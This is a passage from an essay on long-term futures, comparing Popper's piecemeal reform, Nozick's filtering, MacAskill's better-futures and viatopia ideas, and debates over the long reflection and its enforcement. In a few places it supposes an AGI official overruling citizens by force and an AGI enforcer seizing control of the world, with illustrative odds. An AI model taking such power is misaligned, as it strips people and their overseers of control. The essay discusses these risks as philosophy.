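He objects that science can't choose between ultimate aims, just as physics can't tell a scientist whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. People with different ideals will therefore sometimes be unable to settle their disagreement by argument. But the plan needs one definite aim, so its supporters must convert their rivals or crush them. The plan also takes a long time to carry out, and people's ideas tend to change while they are rebuilding their society. If the aim changes too, the work already done may not serve the new one, and planners can keep the aim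 fixed only with propaganda, censorship and force. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes a line he wrote elsewhere, that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few".

Popper would rather have governments fight visible suffering, for example by guaranteeing a minimum income, building hospitals and teaching everyone to read, and leave happiness to private life. He thinks people agree about such evils much more easily than about ideals, and he refuses to sacrifice any generation for later ones. He is still open to ambitious reforms, and thinks an international court and police force could suppress wars of aggression much as states suppress crime.

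Popper moves too quickly from disagreement to violence. Rival utopians can divide territory or trade with one another, so they need to crush their rivals only if their plan requires everyone to live the same way. AGI would also change his argument about keeping the aim constant, because an AGI official could keep to the founders' aim for centuries without any propaganda. But if the citizens came to hate the plan, the AGI would have to overrule them by force, which is the tyranny Popper feared.

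People also agree less about evils than Popper suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) lists things that different moral views regard as present-day catastrophes, including over 70 million abortions a year, the suffering of tens of billions of farm animals, sex before marriage, and capitalism. Popper's own examples, such as poverty and disease, are unusually easy to agree on.

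According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes society and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for a society that keeps learning. It also gives anyone who wants a blueprint to last a reason to stop people from learning, and Popper thought Plato's *Republic* was designed to prevent all political change.

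### Filtering many experiments

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, so he also doubts that one kind of community could be best for all of them.

Nozick contrasts two ways of looking for a good society. One is to work out what the best society would be like and build it, and the other, which he calls filtering, is to start with many candidates and remove the bad ones. He prefers filtering because people know too little about one another to design well. In his proposal, anyone may found a community and invite others to join. Communities that people like will grow and others will copy them, while the rest will shrink. A community may be communist, celibate or very strict, provided its members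 chose it and may leave. The state only protects people from force and fraud and enforces their contracts.

As in Hayek's case for markets, nobody has to know the answer in advance, but what survives depends on the filter. Nozick's filter keeps communities that adults want to live in, while the filter in Hanson's race to the stars keeps whoever launches ships fastest. Someone therefore has to choose the filter and protect it, which is itself a kind of design. Nozick's filter also does little for anyone who can't move. For example, a community could be very popular even if it tortures animals or uses up resources its members' grandchildren will need.

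Nozick himself noticed that children pose a difficulty. A strict religious community may not want its children to know that people live very differently elsewhere. But unless they find out, their right to leave will be worth little when they grow up. To protect that right, the state would have to make the community teach its children about the ways of life its founders wanted to escape.

The futurist Kevin Kelly expects gradual improvement rather than a perfect society. He calls this "protopia", a condition that gets slightly better all the time even though each solution brings new problems. A net improvement of 1% a year would make life 2.7 times as good after a century, while a net decline of 1% a year would leave it only 37% as good. Kelly's hope therefore depends on a small difference between the benefits of new solutions and the problems they create, both of which are large and impossible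 to measure precisely.

In his Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill treats protopia and Popper's piecemeal engineering as the same outlook. He sees much merit in it but doubts that it can guide people through the arrival of superintelligence, when many enormous problems will come at once. Someone will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Popper could answer that people should deal with the most urgent evil first, but that rule works less well when a danger has no victims yet. If a company claimed an uninhabited galaxy next year, nobody would suffer for a very long time, so a piecemeal reformer would have little reason to object until it was too late.

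Piecemeal reform also relies on learning from mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that people can't learn to avoid extinction this way, because nobody would be left to try again.

### The case for aiming

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a society that only solves its obvious problems would probably miss most of what it could have achieved. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could realistically reach. They use gambles to compare how good futures are. If a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than the certainty of a third future, then that third future is worth less than half as much as the best.

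Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. But its inhabitants might own digital minds as property, which could be a terrible wrong. Or they might give those minds the vote, lose every election to them, and see everything distinctively human disappear. They might also misjudge whether knowledge and friendship matter as well as bliss, and so make the wrong choice about whether to fill the galaxies with blissful machines, without anyone noticing the mistake.

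Forethought's essay suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors. If each factor has a score between 0 and 1, then

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

If a society's value is the product of its scores on five factors, each from 0 to 1, then a society that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.1, even though its average score is 0.82. If the factors are independent and every score is equally likely, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Only about 0.6% of futures in this model are at least half as good as the best realistic one, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as better than 99.99% of the alternatives.

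That 0.6% depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about space and population. If the five scores always matched, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The modeller also chooses the number of factors. Splitting the treatment of digital minds into their legal status and their welfare would halve the model's average value for the future without any new evidence. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that the scores leave out futures worse than nothing, which are easy to imagine.

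MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more systematic argument that doesn't rely on this model. Suppose value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Then a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To use the resources well, people would also have to find their most valuable use, which may be far better than nearly all the others.

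One objection is that value has an upper limit, and that one happy solar system already gets halfway there. But if the theory counts good and bad things separately, with equal limits on each, one miserable solar system gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation of 10²² stars could then lose half its value because of a single bad system. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to resources.

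The theories that are easier to satisfy subtract the bad from the good, then set a fairly low limit on how much the difference humanity makes can count. But they also have odd results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a larger number of happy galaxies, these theories imply that adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

All this assumes that people can rank any two futures and compare gambles between them consistently. Someone who thinks a world of monks is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world of artists will deny that one future can be "half as good" as another. Many people would also refuse to risk a 10% chance of extinction to get the best future instead of the common-sense utopia. By the essay's definition, this implies that the utopia is more than 90% as good as the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse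 accept that their conclusion is counterintuitive. They also admit that the proportional theory can seem fanatical, since it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Their illustrative figures show how much depends on the theory. The cautious option in the table has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst possible future. Extinction counts as 0 and the best future as 1.

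| Theory of value | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

The theories in the rows don't share a common unit, so nobody can simply average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that several reasonable ways of combining such theories lead to different recommendations.

In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wonderful for everyone in it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks it is far less clear how much anyone can do to improve the quality of the future than to prevent extinction. He calls this practical objection the strongest argument against his own view.

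If the target really is narrow, people are unlikely to hit it by accident or by following a plan drawn up today, since one serious moral mistake in the plan could ruin the result. So the argument gives people more reason to learn what to aim for than to start carrying out a plan.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a period for doing this. *What is existential security?* sets out the three phases of Ord's strategy, from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first makes the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters low and keeps it low. It then reflects on what is valuable, and finally acts on what it has learned. Ord thinks people need enough confidence about the general direction before each step they can't take back, such as redesigning human biology, but don't need to finish moral philosophy first.

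*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the idea. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. One of his reasons was that Aristotle defended slavery despite thinking very carefully about ethics, so people today are probably making equally bad mistakes. He also thought waiting would sacrifice little, because if civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as seven hours of an 80-year human life.

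AI systems would help by producing arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience. People would make the judgements themselves, or hand them over very gradually. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. If people never agreed, they could divide the universe between their ideals.

The seven hours are a small sacrifice only for civilisation as a whole. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up benefits for people further from them in time than the pyramid builders are from us. Popper would have made the same objection.

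### Hanson's attack

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require a world government. Most irreversible changes result from many small decisions that push in the same direction. Nobody decided to make American suburbs depend on cars, for example, but changing them now would be enormously expensive. A treaty against a few specific dangers, such as nuclear war, doesn't stop such changes. An authority that could stop them would have to interfere in ordinary life almost everywhere.

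Hanson also fears that the period would never end. After centuries in a static world of debate, people might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going. If 50 blocs each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to stop, there would be only about an 8% chance that all of them would agree.

The reflection could also fail in the opposite way, if someone breaks the agreement. Stocker points out that whoever left for the stars first might gain a huge advantage, and that people have more reason to break the agreement if they expect someone else to. If each of 200 states had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out each year, the reflection would have only a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker concludes that it would need authoritarian institutions to restrain people, but whether to create such institutions is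 the kind of question the reflection was meant to answer. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that reducing risk and keeping options open often conflict, so it may make no sense to finish one before starting the other.

Hanson's last objection, which he takes from Stocker, is that people can't solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* develops this objection, arguing that war and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world and that engineering teaches people to reason carefully. It also argues that without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people use moral arguments to fight for a larger share.

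This argument is stronger for habits of thought than for values. Bad physics can make a bridge fall down, but bad values can succeed in practice, as when the slave trade made money for centuries. People do still learn about values from practice, for instance by seeing what happens after a country legalises divorce. So a period of reflection would need to allow plenty of social experiments, but it is less clear that it would need an expanding economy or new weapons.

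### Replies to Hanson

Ord replied to Hanson in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, until people judged each one safe enough. He would let philosophy, politics, religion and civil society continue the messy process that has improved morality over the past three thousand years, rather than hold a formal worldwide seminar. He thinks the reflection would ideally last for thousands of years.

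This answers much of Hanson's first objection. An authority that only blocked superintelligence and interstellar ships could leave cities, families and most inventions alone. But it would protect people's options only from a few dramatic decisions, while ordinary changes, including any cultural drift, kept accumulating. The authority would also have to stop secret superintelligence projects everywhere, which might take a great deal of surveillance. In *The Precipice*, Ord hoped that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough.

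Other defenders replied that Hanson simply has different values. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of copied human minds that work most of the time for little more than it costs to run them, and many readers find it horrifying. Hanson responded that this world contains much that he values, probably more than today's does, and that he would prefer it to an endless reflection. The difference in values explains how he ranks the outcomes, but it doesn't affect his prediction that a power able to stop change might never give up control, which someone who dreaded the age of em could also make.

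In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), Wei Dai wants people to first correct flaws such as competing for status and overrating their own wisdom. Ord regards this correction as part of the long reflection, but would deal with current emergencies first. Wei Dai, however, thinks humanity can't be secure until the correction is mostly complete, because flawed people could lock in a mistake or stop too early.

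Wei Dai bases his hope on the moral progress people have made before, for reasons he calls mysterious. One commenter on his post suggests that people may have become kinder largely because machines made kindness easier, as when a rich household no longer needs slaves to do its work. If so, there is less reason for Dai's hope, and delaying technology might delay moral progress too.

### Viatopia and its critics

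MacAskill intends viatopia ("by way of this place") to be broader than the long reflection, which is one form it could take. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career they want but would benefit from a good education anyway, and to lost travellers who climb a hill to look around. He doesn't name a destination as a utopian would, but he thinks, unlike Kelly or Popper, that people should judge today's decisions by whether they put society in a good position to find one.

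In Forethought's essay, MacAskill describes what such a position involves by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things a society could use whatever future its members prefer. He suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low risk of catastrophe. He also includes conditions that help a society direct its future, such as open options, time and motivation to reflect, and debates that better arguments tend to win.

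These goods are less neutral than their name suggests. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that some conservative and religious people think technological progress destroys the ways of life they value most, so they may see greater technological ability as a change for the worse. The goods can also conflict, since the knowledge that cures a disease may help someone design a worse one. A low risk of catastrophe is the easiest of these goods to defend, because extinction would ruin almost everyone's plans.

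One reader of the essay suggested that markets could already keep the future open if governments broke up monopolies, taxed pollution and other harms, and redistributed income. Nobody would have to define a good future, because it would emerge from what people chose to buy. Another reader objected that an efficient market can leave billions of people in poverty, so a good outcome would depend mostly on the redistribution. Markets also need an authority stronger than any company, because a company that could buy control of every army would end the competition that was supposed to keep the future open.

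A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that society should always remain a viatopia, treating its answer about what to aim for as provisional even after aeons, because what seems like a grand vision may be a narrow dead end. This seems right for beliefs, since people can act on an answer while staying willing to revise it. But some choices can't be revised later. If a civilisation never settles distant galaxies because doing so might be wrong, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry them out of reach, and the civilisation will have chosen by default to leave them empty.

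Another reader doubted that there is any "we" to hold the discussion. The reader argued that if humanity could agree on where to go, it would already have done so, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia does, but people would still have to agree on the rules that keep options open.

### Who enforces openness?

Some people will want to break those rules. A religious movement may want to found a society that nobody can leave, a company may want to build superintelligence before its rivals, and settlers may want to claim the nearest stars. Stopping them closes an option for each of them, but failing to stop them may close options for everyone else.

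Popper considered a similar problem with tolerance and argued that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will destroy both itself and tolerance, so its institutions must distinguish attack from defence. By analogy, the authorities would stop only acts that take options away from other people. This rule would clearly cover an invasion, but it is harder to say whether someone who makes a million copies of himself before an election, or who reaches an empty star first, is attacking anyone.

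To stop a superintelligence project anywhere on Earth, the enforcer would need enough information and force to take over the world itself. Suppose that without an enforcer, there is a 20% chance each century that someone permanently closes off humanity's options. The chance that they stay open for a thousand years is then about 11%. If an enforcer cuts the risk from others to 2% a century but has a 5% chance each century of seizing control itself, the thousand-year chance rises to about 49%. If the enforcer's chance of seizing control is 20% instead, the thousand-year chance falls to about 9%, which is worse than having no enforcer. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for an enforcer depends largely on whether people can limit its power.

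One way to limit an enforcer's power is to give its authority an expiry date. In 1689 the English Parliament passed a law that let the army punish mutiny and desertion, but only for less than a year. A king who wanted a disciplined army therefore had to keep going back to Parliament. Britain still renews its military law this way, now with a new act every five years. Similarly, MacAskill suggests a one-year constitution for the world after AGI, which the nations would then renegotiate. If developers could reliably give an AGI enforcer the goal of standing down on a certain date, it might be more likely to do so than a general would.

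Expiry works much less well for the rules themselves. If a ban on launching interstellar ships lapsed for even one year, someone could launch one. Frequent votes make a lapse likely. A ban that needed renewal every decade, with a 95% chance each time, would have a 60% chance of lasting a century and only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, each renewal would need a 99.9% chance of passing, and the expiry date would then hardly ever end the ban.

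A temporary rule can also become permanent. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Most of them probably chose well, but voters who have grown up under a bad rule may renew it because they can't imagine living without it, as Hanson fears. So expiry dates are much better suited to the enforcer's powers, where a lapse leaves people freer, than to bans on acts that nobody can undo.

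Many coexisting societies offer another kind of protection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a world with diverse cultures and fairly free migration, in which no country could grow strong enough to conquer the rest. If each of 20 societies has a 10% chance of discovering a much better way to live, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But if each also has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins all of them, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. Diversity helps with mistakes that stay within a society's borders, such as a bad school system, but the societies still need common rules, and someone to enforce them, for mistakes that spread, such as an uncontrolled superintelligence.

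Migration is also an imperfect measure of which society is better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes a hypothetical society that is pleasant but has no children, and survives only because people keep arriving from a slightly less pleasant one that does have children. Counting migrants would rank the childless society higher, even though it couldn't exist alone.

The same essay criticises MacAskill's suggestion that international law might stop any country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops companies from dominating a market. American and European antitrust law forbids unfair ways of becoming a monopoly but allows a company to be one. A population limit would also force the most attractive countries to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live. A ban on conquest would avoid this problem and be easier to justify, but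 it would let a country grow peacefully until it was strong enough to ignore the ban.
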